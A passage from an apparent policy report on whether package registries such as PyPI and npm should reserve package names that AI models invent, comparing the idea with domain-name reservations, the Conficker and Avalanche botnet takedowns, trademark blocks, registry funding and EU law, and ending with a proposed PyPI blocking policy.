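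Churilov concludes from the six-month registration data that the conditions for oracle poisoning occur but are rare. A registry that used placeholders could do far more damage than those rare cases. The 88 Python names that all five models invented account for 39 percent of all mentions of invented names. If PyPI reserved those names with placeholders and a company then trained a model against a fresh copy of its package list, the training would reward many of models' most common mistakes.

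Nobody has yet demonstrated this on a real model, and a careful company could avoid it. Spracklen and colleagues recommend auditing the list before using it, which would be easy if registries marked their placeholders clearly. Prohibited names don't require this audit because they never get onto the list.

Placeholders would also distort studies of the problem. A researcher who counts a name as invented only if it is missing from the registry would stop counting the reserved names, and would mistake the drop for an improvement in the models. Churilov's comparison of dates avoids this error, but other studies would need a similar correction. Without it, a registry could not tell when models had stopped producing a reserved name.

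### Wrong names that already belong to someone

No form of reservation can help when the wrong name already belongs to another package. About half of the names that *Names Can Hurt* flagged as invented belonged to existing packages. The four of these packages that Schipper looked up in September 2026 had been dormant for years.

| Name on PyPI | Last release | What the user probably wanted |
|---|---|---|
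| `pil` | Long dormant, date not given | `pillow`, for editing images |
| `faiss` | April 2019 | `faiss-cpu`, for searching large sets of data |
| `tabula` | November 2012 | `tabula-py`, for extracting tables from PDF files |
| `haystack` | July 2017 | `haystack-ai`, for building language-model applications |

The old `haystack` package, for example, searches a running program's memory for data structures and has nothing to do with language models.

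But the count in *Names Can Hurt*, 90 of 179 flags, probably overstates how often models recommend the wrong package. The study collected names from import lines as well as install commands, and all four names in the table are the correct import names for the packages on the right. `pil` and `faiss` alone account for 46 of the 90 flags. In many of these cases, the code may have been fine, and the danger would arise only if a person or an agent then used the module's name in an install command. The study also acknowledges that it didn't check whether each flagged package was really a poor lookalike. One of the classifier's main signals was the number of maintainers, which PyPI's public interface doesn't normally reveal.

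Schipper also examined a month of work by coding agents on one computer. The agents had proposed 34 different package names, and only one was missing from the registries. That was a false alarm, because the name belonged to a tool that Schipper had written but never published. An early version of Schipper's script had also mistaken three ordinary English words for package names, and all three were in the registries. One had no versions and no listed maintainer. The sample is tiny, but it shows that finding a name in a registry proves little when registries hold millions of names.

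The owner of a name like `tabula` has done nothing wrong, so a warning would be fairer than taking the name away. The agent's software could give the warning, since it has access to the task the user has set.

### A reply that marks a name as reserved

Registries could improve on a plain "not found" by returning an error stating that the name is reserved and that no real project has ever used it. The install would still fail, but an agent could then search for the right package instead of looking for another version.

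PyPI already has part of what it would need to tell an agent that a name is reserved. *PEP 792* (Woodruff and Tuesca, 2025), accepted in July 2025, sets out a standard way for Python registries to publish a project's status so that software can read it. PyPA's *Project Status Markers*, the current text of the standard, lists four statuses (active, archived, quarantined and deprecated), none of which means reserved.

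The "quarantined" status comes closest. A registry must refuse uploads to a quarantined project and must not offer its files, so an install fails. The standard also lets a registry give a reason, such as that the name never belonged to a real project, but PyPI (2025) did not publish reasons when it introduced the markers that August. The status would also be misleading, because it describes a project as generally unsafe. A reviewer in the forum thread on *PEP 792* pointed out that quarantine may be temporary and that people could take it as proof of malware.

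A more basic problem is that a status belongs to a project, and a prohibited name has no project. PyPI would have to create an empty one to carry the marker. Any check that looked only for the project's page would then pass, and training methods might count the name as real. Adding a fifth status called "reserved" would fix the misleading label, but it would still require the empty project.

PyPI could avoid the problem by keeping its 404 reply and adding a short explanation that software can read, since web servers can send text along with an error. Older package managers would still report "not found" and existing checks would still fail, as they should, while newer tools could pass the explanation to the agent. This would need a new standard and changes to pip and other clients. The explanation would also let an attacker test whether a name is reserved, but anyone can already learn that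 by trying to upload a package under it.

npm's holding packages already carry a marker, the version number `0.0.1-security`. An agent's software could refuse any package whose latest version has that number. But clients that don't know the convention would still install the placeholder, and npm's standard text about malicious code would be false for a name that never had a package. For invented names, npm would do better to return "not found" with an explanation as well.

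Reserving some names could make people too confident about the names that aren't reserved. The reviewer in the *PEP 792* thread worried that marking some projects as dangerous would encourage people to believe that everything else on PyPI is safe. Another participant agreed that the standard should make clear that "not quarantined doesn't mean safe".

Bagmar and Saraf propose a reputation service that agents could query before every install, much as web browsers check addresses against lists of dangerous sites. Registries or outside companies could run it. Unlike a reservation, the service could warn an agent that `tabula` is probably not the package it wants, although someone would have to decide which packages deserve a warning.

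## What reserving domain names in advance has achieved and cost

Package registries have little experience blocking long lists of names, but the domain name system has reserved names in advance since 1999. ICANN, a non-profit in California, decides which endings exist, such as .com or .org, and writes the contracts for the registries that run most of them. Country endings such as .cn follow their own countries' rules.

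### Names set aside by standard

Programmers used to test software with domain endings they had made up. If somebody later created a real ending with the same name, the test version would hide it. Test code might also end up running on the public internet, which its author never expected. To avoid these problems, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, reserved .test, .example, .invalid and .localhost in 1999.

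This was about the easiest reservation possible, because nobody had bought names under these endings and so nobody lost anything. Manual writers could now print addresses that would never belong to a stranger. *Special-Use Domain Names* (Cheshire and Krochmal, 2013), an IETF document, later set out when such a reservation is appropriate and started an official list.

The most recent case took much longer, almost four years from recommendation to reservation. In 2020 ICANN's security advisers recommended reserving one ending for companies' private networks. According to Sinha (2024), who chaired ICANN's board, the name had to be technically valid, unused, short, meaningful and not confusingly similar to an existing ending. The IETF's *Private use top-level domain* (2024) describes how ICANN agreed on a selection procedure and then chose .internal. The board reserved it permanently in July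 2024.

Reserving .internal doesn't stop anyone from using a different made-up name. In *INTERNAL*, McConachie (2024) only hopes that network administrators will switch to it over time. These standards give people a safe name to use instead of an unsafe one, which would help when a model is writing an example that needs a dummy name, but not when it presents an invented package name as real.

### Names that computers were already requesting

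Many companies gave their internal computers names ending in .corp, and many home routers used .home. A company's own server normally answered requests for its internal names. But when an employee opened a laptop in a hotel, the same request could reach the root servers, which hold the list of real endings, and they would reply "not found".

In 2012 companies applied to ICANN to run hundreds of new domain endings, including .corp, .home and .mail. Whoever won .corp would have begun to receive requests meant for other companies' private networks, which engineers call a name collision. Murphy (2024), in *It's official, .internal is blocked forever*, gives name collisions and leaks of private data as the reasons for reserving .internal.

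ICANN hired Interisle Consulting Group to measure the problem, and in 2013 Interisle counted how often each proposed ending appeared in recordings of root-server traffic. .home and .corp appeared far more often than the rest. ICANN put both on hold, and a second consultancy, JAS Global Advisors, recommended reserving .mail too. In February 2018 ICANN's board ended about twenty applications for the three names and offered to return each $185,000 fee. The applicants had waited more than five years. By the 2026 round the base fee was $227,000, according to webhosting.today's *ICANN meets June 8* (2026), so applicants have good reason to want to know about such blocks before they pay.

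Query logs were good evidence here because they recorded actual requests, whatever their cause, but they also contained a lot of noise. In late 2013 ICANN let many new domain endings open early if their registries blocked every name that the logs showed under them. Some of these block lists had thousands of names, many of them random letters that Google's Chrome browser had requested to test its connection. The lists resembled the "common 404" blacklist that Coghlan described for PyPI in 2017. If PyPI built one, it would have to filter out similar noise, perhaps by counting only names requested by clients on many unrelated networks.

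A registry can also use its logs to check whether a measure worked. In late 2020 Verisign, which runs .com and .net, received about 27.5 billion requests a day for names used by one botnet, a network of infected computers under a criminal's control. Verisign's *Industry Insights* (2021) explains that the company registered the available names and pointed 1,479 of them at its own servers in three steps. It left about a tenth of the names unconnected for comparison. The requests fell by more than 25 billion a day. PyPI could run a similar test by prohibiting half of a list of invented names and counting the requests for both halves.

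### Breaking things on purpose for 90 days

For most other new endings, ICANN chose a trial period called controlled interruption. For 90 days, the new registry answers requests with the address 127.0.53.53, which points a computer back to itself. Anything that depended on the old "not found" response stops working, but no data leaves the machine. An administrator who finds the odd address in a log can look it up and learn of the collision. The registry can then begin selling names.

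A trial period warns affected companies without permanently withholding the names from honest buyers. It would achieve less for invented package names, because installing a missing package already fails. A trial would be more useful at the end of a reservation. Before releasing a name, PyPI could return an explanatory error for 90 days and count the clients that still request the name.

Some collisions involved existing endings. Early versions of Windows had suggested "corp" as the name of a company's internal network, and some computers set up that way later looked for corp.com when they were away from the office. The journalist Brian Krebs reported in 2020 that Mike O'Connor, who had owned corp.com since 1994, wanted to sell it for $1.7 million. In a 2019 test, the security researcher Jeff Schmidt had found more than 375,000 Windows computers trying to send information to the domain. Microsoft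 bought it in April 2020 for an undisclosed price.

Microsoft's purchase of O'Connor's domain is the closest precedent for a model maker paying to secure a name. Microsoft's product had caused the error, the fix depended on a single name, and old computers would have kept making the mistake whatever Microsoft changed in new ones. However, Microsoft acted voluntarily, more than 20 years after O'Connor registered the domain, and only once it was publicly for sale.

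### Conficker

The largest early attempt to block domain names in advance was a response to Conficker, a worm, which is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows machines. Each day it generated 250 new domain names and tried to contact all of them for instructions. By registering just one of those names, its author could take control of every machine that reached it.

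Researchers soon worked out the calculation, so they knew each day's names in advance. At first they bought the domains. According to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), a small company, Support Intelligence, registered 500 a day at its own expense, and other companies later contributed. This approach had already failed in 2008 against another botnet, Srizbi. The security firm FireEye bought the names Srizbi used but could afford to continue for only about two weeks, and the criminals then regained control.

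In February 2009 the registries of .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz agreed to block the domain names Conficker generated themselves, and ICANN waived its fees. Researchers, Microsoft and the registries formed the Conficker Working Group. Conficker's author then released a new version that, from 1 April, would choose from 50,000 names a day across more than 100 domain endings. The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries in over 100 countries to help.

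Most registries blocked the domain names that the Conficker worm was due to generate. China's registry agreed quickly, and some analysts interviewed for The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, said it even took over names that already had owners without investigating them. A few registries thought that blocking the names would break their national laws. Others wanted court orders, which Piscitello considers a serious obstacle when a new list is due every day. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it.

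The blocking also affected innocent owners, because Conficker's calculation sometimes produced a name that somebody already used. One belonged to Southwest Airlines, and millions of infected computers might have overwhelmed its website on 13 March if the airline had not redirected the traffic. The group researched each of these collisions and had the site taken down if it could not verify the owner. A few legitimate owners complained and got their sites back promptly. Because the names were calculated far ahead, researchers could also look for collisions in advance, and *KYE Conficker*, a technical paper from the Honeynet Project, covers those expected in April.

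In March the group failed to register two names (three, by another count in the same report), and infected machines used them to fetch the more dangerous version. Nearly a million machines changed versions in all. On 1 April the group blocked every name and nothing happened. A week later the author could still send out an update, because the new version also let infected computers pass code directly to one another without using a domain.

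The Rendon Group interviewed fifteen members, and all but one considered the work a success or a qualified success in keeping the author from using the botnet for a major attack. They were much more critical of the effort to clean up the infected computers, which one member called an "absolute failure". At least five million computers were still infected a year after the outbreak.

The effect of the blocking itself is hard to judge, because the botnet's author does not seem to have tried very hard to get around it and may have been frightened off by the publicity. The two missed names are better evidence, since they show what the botnet could do when a name was available.

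Registries did much of the continuing work. *Conficker*, a news article from 2009, reports that the registry operator Afilias had already blocked more than 300,000 names and expected to pass a million within the year. Some country registries later stopped helping because of the work involved. Piscitello concludes that registry block lists "are not scalable", since the worm's author could add names to the list far more easily than the registries could block them.

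### Avalanche

Seven years later, in November 2016, police and prosecutors used the same method against Avalanche, a criminal service that controlled about 20 families of malware. They also made five arrests and seized 39 servers, according to Shadowserver's *Avalanche* (2016). The Shadowserver Foundation, a security non-profit, helped coordinate the blocking of 832,000 names that the malware would generate over the following year.

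The authorities had to repeat the operation because infected computers kept looking up the domain names. Shadowserver's *Avalanche 1,2,3…* (2018) counts 840,000 names in the second year and 854,000 in the third. In 2019 the authorities added almost two million more to cover the next five years. They relied on court orders where they could get them and on voluntary help elsewhere. In the third year German courts could no longer provide orders, so the authorities used American ones instead.

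A single gap in the list can matter a great deal. In 2017 the partners could not obtain one .ru domain because it was off the market. Shadowserver bought it when it came up for sale in August 2018, and infected machines at more than two million additional addresses began to contact it. Shadowserver then lost the domain for some weeks because someone in Russia had wrongly reported it for abuse. A package registry could likewise mistake a researcher's placeholder for abuse.

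The most useful evidence for invented names concerns the domains that already had owners. *A Practical Approach for Taking Down Avalanche Botnets Under Real-World Constraints* (Le Pochat, Van hamme and colleagues, 2020) reports that investigators classified 3,958 of these domains in the 2017 and 2018 rounds and judged 2,411, or 61 percent, to be benign. Seizing every registered name on the list would have taken domains from more honest owners than criminals.

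These overlaps were common partly because some of the malware generated plausible names rather than gibberish. One family joined dictionary words, and another made short strings that were often real words or abbreviations. Some malware also contacted well-known sites, such as the car rental company Sixt's, to hide its other traffic. Nearly all the names that models invent are similarly plausible.

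Checking thousands of owners by hand was slow, so Le Pochat and colleagues trained software to handle the easier cases. It relied heavily on a domain's age and how long it had been in use, since these are hard for an attacker to fake. Combined with human checks of the difficult cases, it was right 97.6 percent of the time and saved 76.9 percent of the manual work in 2019. At that accuracy, a round the size of 2018's would still have about 34 errors. The method also can't classify a name that nobody has registered, a limitation it shares with the package checks that Jiang and colleagues tested.

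### Computing a list and sampling one

Conficker's names came from a function $f$ that used a secret starting value $s$ and the date $t$. The full list for one day was

$$D_t = \{f(s,t,1),\ f(s,t,2),\ \ldots,\ f(s,t,N)\}$$

with $N = 250$ at first and $N = 50{,}000$ later. Once researchers had extracted $f$ and $s$ from the worm, they could calculate the list for any future day and be certain that it contained every name.

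There's no such list for a language model. Researchers can only ask questions and record the answers. If a model gives a certain invented name with probability $p$ in each answer, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ answers is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Each of Churilov's models gave about 40,000 answers. A name that a model produces once in 100,000 answers would have only a 33 percent chance of appearing among them, but if a million users each asked a similar question, it would appear about ten times.

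Churilov's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much such a list misses. The 2,178 names outside the universal set were mentioned 3,664 times in total, so at least 692 of them appeared exactly once. Under the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, the share of future mentions that will be new names is about equal to the share of past mentions whose names appeared only once. That share is at least 692 of 6,363 mentions, or about 11 percent. Real users ask different questions, so the true share is probably higher.

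Some malware has a similar property. Le Pochat and colleagues mention a family called Bedep that used currency exchange rates to calculate its domain names, so nobody could work them out ahead of time. Avalanche used no such data, which is one reason its list could be complete.

However, missing some names does less harm with invented package names than with a botnet. All of Conficker's early machines tried every domain name on the day's list, so a single unreserved name could give Conficker's author control of the whole botnet. If PyPI fails to reserve an invented name, an attacker who registers it can reach only the people and agents that a model gives it to. Reserving a small number of names would therefore be useful even if thousands of others stayed available.

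Unlike Conficker's author, models also don't change their output to escape a block. An attacker could register the next free name, but fewer victims would reach it if the registry had first blocked the names that models invent most often.

### What trademark owners pay

Companies have reserved far more domain names for themselves than standards bodies have for everyone. When the .xxx ending for adult websites opened in 2011, trademark owners outside the industry could block their names for a one-time fee, typically around $200. *XXXtortion?* (Halvorson et al., 2014) found that only 3.8 percent of .xxx domains led to what might be genuine content. Most of the others served defensive or speculative purposes, and brand owners had spent roughly $13 million up front on protection.

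ICANN tried to make this cheaper for the hundreds of endings that followed. Since 2013 a company has been able to record a trademark in the Trademark Clearinghouse, for about $150 a year at the basic rate, and then buy the matching domain in each new ending before the public can. For at least 90 days after an ending opens, anyone else who tries to register the name sees a warning about the trademark but can still register it.

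The warning seems to deter many registrations, though perhaps not only the ones it was meant to stop. In a 2017 review for ICANN, the consultancy Analysis Group found that about 94 percent of attempts that triggered a warning ended without a registration. It couldn't tell how many of these attempts came from squatters and how many from honest buyers who were scared off. Trademarks that people often tried to register included ordinary words such as "hotel" and "cloud". A registry that showed a similar warning for an invented package name might also deter legitimate publishers.

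Registries also sell blocks directly. In 2013, Donuts, which ran about 200 of the new domain endings, began selling a block on a trademark across all of them for roughly $3,000 over five years. This costs much less than buying 200 domains, and another company with a trademark on the same word can still register that name. Maintainers would not pay these fees on PyPI or npm, but they would still have to manage their placeholders.

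The total cost to companies is uncertain. Nielsen surveyed companies for the International Trademark Association in 2017 and found an average cost of about $150,000 a year, but only 33 companies took part, mostly large ones with famous brands.

Defensive registration covers very few of the names an attacker can use. *Seven Months' Worth of Mistakes* (Agten et al., 2015) tracked likely misspellings of the 500 most popular websites. It found that typosquatters were targeting 95 percent of the sites, but few of the owners had registered the misspellings themselves. Names that combine a brand with other words are even harder to cover, because any word can be added. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Kintis et al., 2017) found that such domains were about 100 times more common than misspellings. The Clearinghouse mostly covers exact trademarks, so it would not have stopped the phantom domains that join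 a bank's name to an ordinary word.

### The conditions that mattered

| Names | Who decided | Who paid | How complete the list was | Counterpart among invented names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .example, .test, .invalid, .localhost | The IETF | Almost no cost | Complete by definition | Dummy names in example code |
| .corp, .home, .mail | ICANN's board | Applicants, through years of delay | The most requested endings only | Missing packages that clients already request |
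| Conficker's domains | The working group and each registry | Researchers at first, then registries | Complete except for errors | None, since nobody can compute a model's list |
| Avalanche's domains | Prosecutors, courts and registries | Public bodies, registries and non-profits | Nearly complete | The same, but with more plausible names |
| Brand names in new endings | Each trademark owner | The trademark owner | A small part of the usable names | Placeholders that maintainers publish |

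Advance reservation worked best when few honest people wanted the names. Registries could block a million strings of random letters, for example, without turning away many customers. When the names were plausible, the main task became telling honest owners from criminals. The universal set also consists of plausible names, but it is short enough to review each one individually.

The number of organizations that had to agree also mattered. PyPI can prohibit a name without asking anyone, whereas the early Conficker effort needed a handful of registries and the later one needed more than 100. Coordination is still a problem for domains. GNSO's *Issue Report DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2025), from the ICANN body that makes policy for generic endings, notes that police still have to contact each registry separately and that no central office distributes the lists. GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2026),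 a briefing for the governments that advise ICANN, still listed a central mechanism among its aims in June 2026.

Whether some of these efforts lasted depended on money. FireEye's ended when its funds ran out, while the one against Conficker survived because ICANN waived its fees and registries took over from volunteers. ICANN later created a formal waiver for such emergencies. According to *ICANN85* (2026) by CENTR, the association of European country registries, the waiver is needed because ICANN's contracts require a registry that wants to register a dangerous name itself to go through a separate company and pay a fee for each domain. In ICANN's *CPH DNS Abuse Comm Update* (2026), a recorded discussion among registries and police, ICANN's John Crain could not recall ever refusing a waiver.

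Crain also described how reservations can outlast their purpose when nobody plans their end. Many of the botnets' names were dangerous only for a day or two, but most registries had no system for such short blocks. Their staff entered the whole lists by hand and left the names blocked. Some registries still block hundreds of thousands of names that Crain said arguably no longer need blocking.

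## Who should keep the list, pay for it and answer for mistakes

Blocks like those Crain described stay in place after they stop being useful when nobody has the job of reviewing them. For invented package names, that job could go to the registries, the model makers, a body that several registries share, security companies or volunteers. For web domains, it could also go to the companies whose brands the names imitate.

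### What PyPI and npm can spare

At the PyCon US conference in 2026, Mike Fiedler, PyPI's safety and security engineer, reported that people create between 8,000 and 24,000 projects on PyPI each month. *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person* (Hopper, 2026) says Fiedler is PyPI's only full-time safety employee. A handful of volunteer administrators help. *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (OpenSSF, 2026), a joint statement by organisations that run or support registries, gives a higher rate of nearly 900 new packages a day. Even at 8,000 a month, reviewing every name by hand would mean checking about 260 a day.

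The same few people deal with malware. PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 92 percent of them within a day. It also resolved roughly 500 requests about names and 2,221 from people who had lost access to their accounts. Before PyPI hired its first support specialist in July 2024, it had no written procedures for this work.

A list of invented names would add little to that load if it stayed short. In Churilov's data, people registered 22 of the 1,746 invented Python names in about six months. If PyPI had blocked all 1,746 and received an appeal for each of the 22, it would have had about 44 extra requests a year, or 9 percent more. Blocking only the universal set would have added two at most.

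Much of the money for PyPI's security comes from outside. Fiedler's and Seth Larson's jobs at the Python Software Foundation both depend on funding from Alpha-Omega, according to Linuxiac's *Python Software Foundation Receives $1.5 Million From Anthropic*. Amazon, Citi, Google and Microsoft back Alpha-Omega, which has a budget of more than $7 million a year for all open-source software. A list of reserved names would be a preventive measure, but registries spend most of their resources on staying online and responding to abuse, which leaves little for prevention, according to Alpha-Omega's *The Economics of Package Registries and Why It Matters*.

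AI companies have begun to contribute. In January 2026 the Python Software Foundation announced $1.5 million from Anthropic over two years. Three months earlier, the foundation had withdrawn its application for a US government science grant (Willison, 2026, *13th January 2026*). Part of Anthropic's gift will pay for tools that automatically review every package uploaded to PyPI (Help Net Security, *Anthropic backs Python Software Foundation security work with $1.5 million*). In March the Linux Foundation (2026) announced another $12.5 million for open-source security from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI.

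Churilov's test run cost about $1,160, so testing models four times a year would cost less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annual gift to the foundation. Staff time is harder to find, and a two-year gift is a poor basis for a list that somebody has to review every year. Donors may also be reluctant to fund a public record of their own models' mistakes. Alpha-Omega argues that registries can't rely on donations alone, but it sees problems with the alternatives too. If registries charged for downloads, for example, companies would copy the packages and share them.

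npm is in a different position because GitHub, which Microsoft owns, runs it. GitHub was one of the donors in March, as it explains in GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*. It doesn't appear to publish how many people handle npm's disputes or how long they take. npm can probably afford a list more easily than PyPI can, but outsiders have no figures to judge its efforts by. GitHub also makes Copilot, so it could compare the package names that its own assistant suggests with the missing names that npm's users request.

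### Dividing the work

| Candidate | What it knows | What it can do | Who can hold it to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Which missing names clients request | Block or release a name for all its users | Publishers who appeal, and the registry's owner |
| Model maker | Which names its models give in real use | Retrain models, add checks to agents, pay | Its customers, and perhaps courts |
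| Shared body such as OpenSSF | What its members tell it | Test models once for every registry | Its members and funders |
| Security company | Which packages carry malware | Protect its own customers | Its customers |
| Volunteer | What their own tests show | Occupy a name until the registry objects | The registry |
| Brand owner, for domains | Its own brands and plans | Buy or block matching domains | Other claimants to the name |

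The registry should make the final decision, since nobody else can both block a package name for everyone and release it again. The programmer in *typosquatting nltk on pypi* reached the same conclusion after holding a misspelled name for seven months. PyPI removed the placeholder and prohibited the name, which the programmer now considers safer because an attacker who took over a volunteer's account could replace the harmless package. Fiedler reports that in July 2025 attackers tricked four PyPI users into giving up their login details and then uploaded two releases of a real package, `num2words`.

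Security companies find malicious packages quickly, so they are well placed to supply evidence. They are less suited to judging it, because a company that sells protection against invented names benefits from a long and frightening list.

Only model makers can measure how often their models invent package names in real use, rather than in response to a researcher's questions. A company could look up every package name in its models' answers and count those missing from the registries. It could then give registries only the names and counts, and keep the conversations private. Nothing obliges it to do so, and most of the companies that Spira and colleagues contacted treated such errors as outside their security programmes.

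A shared body could save each registry from paying for its own tests. In May 2026 several registries and foundations formed the Sustaining Package Registries Working Group, whose aims include common policy frameworks and sharing information about threats (Rust Foundation, 2026). But the group deals mainly with money, and GitHub, which runs npm, is not among the twelve organisations that signed OpenSSF's statement. A common list without npm would miss the largest of these registries.

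Domain registries also want a coordinator. In the March 2026 discussion at ICANN, they proposed that someone, perhaps ICANN, pass information between investigators and registries during large attacks. They also suggested a single fee waiver for all registries instead of a separate one for each. Brand owners can help with domains mainly because they know what they are about to launch. A bank can buy the obvious domain for a new service before announcing it, though it can't buy every plausible variation.

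### Logs of failed requests

A registry's logs of failed requests are the best evidence for a list, because they record what people and agents try to install. When Python's developers discussed using PyPI's logs this way in 2017, Donald Stufft thought PyPI lacked only someone with the time to design and build a good solution. Nick Timkovich, who had suggested automatically blocking the most common missing names, wanted to start by logging the requests. No registry appears to have published such data since.

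The logs would be just as useful to an attacker, and Nesbitt has heard people call them "toxic waste". They can also contain the names of companies' private packages. In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan revealed that he had used dependency confusion to run his code inside more than 35 companies. He had found the private names by searching leaked files and error messages, a search that an attacker with a registry's logs could skip.

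Logs also show who makes a mistake. The misspelled name in *typosquatting nltk on pypi* had 28,839 installs from 10,938 internet addresses, including a few at Apple, Pfizer, the US Food and Drug Administration and Singapore's defence research laboratory. An attacker could use such records to choose names that people at valuable targets install by mistake.

Registries should therefore keep the raw logs private and let researchers submit names to check. A researcher would send PyPI a list like Churilov's, and PyPI would count the requests for each name and return only whether the count passed a threshold. Neither would have to share all its data with the other.

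Counting only names requested from many unrelated networks would remove random noise and most private names, since requests for a private name come mainly from one company. But Nesbitt suspects that models can learn private names from leaked code and suggest them to strangers, although he knows of no attack that used this. Blocking such a name on PyPI would protect the company, but publishing the name would expose the company.

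PyPI's existing blocklist is not public, as PC Perspective's *The PyPi Revival Hijack Attack Is Both Horrible And Incredibly Embarassing* (2024) notes. Secrecy makes it hard for a publisher to tell whether PyPI had a good reason for a block or thought of one afterwards. Cryptography offers a way round this. For each blocked name $n$, PyPI could publish a code

$$c = H(n, e, t, r)$$

where $e$ is the evidence, $t$ is the date and $r$ is a long random number. $H$ is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that nobody can practically reverse. A publisher whom PyPI refused would receive $n$, $e$, $t$ and $r$, compute $c$ and look for it among the codes that PyPI had already published. The random number is necessary because package names are easy to guess. Without it, an attacker could try millions of plausible names with the standard reasons and see which codes matched.

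This would let a refused publisher check one entry, but nobody outside PyPI could check the whole list unless PyPI showed it to an auditor. Secrecy would also fail if somebody leaked the list, as Churilov did by accident.

### What law and contracts require

Companies that sell software have the clearest duties. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for software and connected devices on the EU market. A manufacturer must exercise due diligence when it builds other people's components into its product, including free open-source ones. For example, it can check whether a component gets regular security updates or appears in a public database of vulnerabilities. An attacker's new package might well pass the database check, because nobody would have reported it yet, but it would have no history of updates. The act applies in full only from December 2027, according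 to BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*.

The act requires much less of registries. According to one of its recitals, the numbered explanations before the rules, hosting software through a package manager does not by itself count as putting it on the market. The act places lighter duties on "open-source software stewards", organisations that give sustained support to open-source products for commercial use and play a main role in keeping them viable. The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires a steward to document a security policy that encourages secure development and the proper handling and voluntary reporting of vulnerabilities.

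Hosting software can count as sustained support, but the Python Software Foundation hardly plays a main role in keeping each of PyPI's 857,000 projects viable. Rybczynska (2025), in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*, notes that no earlier law defined the role of open source steward and that many questions about it remain. However these are answered, a duty to help developers secure their products does not seem to cover a name that has no product.

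Makers of coding agents may have more to answer for than makers of chatbots. The act treats remote processing as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for designing that processing and the product needs it for one of its functions. On a plain reading, this includes a company's own model when an agent on the user's computer depends on it. But the act leaves out websites that don't support such a product, so these rules might not cover a chatbot that people use only in a browser, even if it gave the same wrong name as the agent.

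Nobody is clearly liable for an invented name itself. A separate EU directive makes manufacturers liable for damage from unsafe products even when they are not at fault. A victim could argue that an agent is unsafe if it installs packages without checking them. The agent's manufacturer would probably reply that the attacker caused the damage, or that the user approved the command. No court appears to have decided such a case. In practice users bear the loss, and one commenter in *Slopsquatting for the common good* thinks they should, calling invented names "vibe coders' responsibility".

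Liability could also discourage registries from keeping a list. If courts treated a list as a promise to block every dangerous name, a registry would face less legal risk without one. Lawmakers who wanted registries to keep lists would have to protect those that did so in good faith but missed a name.

Domain registries have firmer duties, because ICANN can enforce its contracts. Under ICANN's *Advisory* on rules in force since April 2024, a registry with good evidence that somebody is using one of its domains for phishing or malware must act promptly. At the least, it must pass the evidence to the registrar, the company that manages the registration. A registry that doesn't can lose its contract. Registries must also check their domains regularly for abuse, according to ICANN's *2024 Global Amendments to the 2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement*.

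All of this starts with a registered domain, and so would a stricter rule now under discussion. ICANN (2026) describes the present approach to abusive domains as "one-at-a-time". Its working group proposes that registrars also investigate a customer's other domains once one proves abusive (CADE, *ICANN opens public comment on DNS abuse mitigation proposals*).

No registry has to reserve a phantom domain just because a model invented it. The advisory mentions unregistered names only in an example where police show a registry a list of domains that a botnet will use and the registry agrees to take them over. ICANN's voluntary *Framework for Registry Operator to Respond to Security Threats* also lets a registry reserve such names, and advises it to agree on a time limit with whoever made the request.

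### A policy that PyPI could adopt

PyPI's maintainers could adopt the following policy under their existing power to prohibit names. Its numbers are judgements, and PyPI should adjust them after counting real requests.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Models from at least two companies give the name in answers to ordinary questions, in two tests a month apart, and clients on at least 20 unrelated networks request it within 90 days. A name also qualifies if instructions in at least 20 owners' public repositories tell people or agents to install it, or if it once hosted malware and a current model still suggests it. |
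| Block | PyPI prohibits the name, so requests for it return "not found". Existing projects keep their names. |
| Notice | A publisher who tries to use the name learns the reason, the date of the block, the date of the next review and how to appeal. |
| Appeal | PyPI releases the name to the first applicant with a working project and public source code. If support staff don't decide within 14 days, the Packaging Workgroup does so within another 14. |
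| Expiry | PyPI repeats the tests after 12 months and releases names that no longer qualify. It adds no names while any review is overdue. |
| Audit | Once a year, an outsider who neither funds PyPI nor supplies names checks the list and publishes the numbers of blocks, refusals, appeals and errors. |

Under the evidence rule, PyPI waits up to 90 days for enough requests before blocking a name, but an attacker can register the name on the day a model produces it. PyPI could avoid most of this delay by blocking a name for 90 days as soon as it passes the model tests, and extending the block only if enough requests arrive. Requiring only the model tests would be simpler, but PyPI would then block many names that nobody requests. Relying on requests alone would be worse, because anyone with rented computers on 20 networks could request a rival's planned name until PyPI blocked it.

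When an agent gets "not found" for a blocked name, it may guess another name, which an attacker may have registered. PyPI should therefore test common agents on a sample of blocked names before adding more names to the list.

Attackers can learn from a precise notice which names to try on other registries. PyPI could limit the damage by showing the evidence only to verified accounts and allowing each account a few such notices a month. An attacker with many accounts would get round the limit, as the 2025 campaign showed. Vague notices also cause problems. In the thread on Lev's proposal, the Apache project's members had to use a list of possible reasons on PyPI's help page to work out why they couldn't have a name.

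The appeal rule may stop few determined attackers. An attacker with a coding model can produce a small working project with public source code in an afternoon, wait for PyPI to hand over the name, and add malware later. PyPI could hold every release under such a name for automatic review during the first year, perhaps using the tools that Anthropic's gift will pay for. Asking for stronger proof, such as a company's registration papers, would mostly hurt hobbyists.

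Stopping new blocks while reviews are overdue could leave a dangerous name open just because the staff are busy. Without that pressure to finish reviews, though, old entries would probably pile up, as they did at the domain registries. An exception for names with a malware history would cover the most urgent cases.

An auditor could check all 88 names on the list in a few days, though the audit might take money from malware response. If the list grew to 500 names and 5 percent of the entries were wrong, a random sample of 50 would have a better than 90 percent chance of including at least one mistake. PyPI has used outside auditors before. Fiedler reports that the company Trail of Bits carried out PyPI's second security audit with money from the Sovereign Tech Agency. An independent auditor could be harder to find for this list, because many organisations with the right expertise either fund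 PyPI or sell protection against malicious packages.
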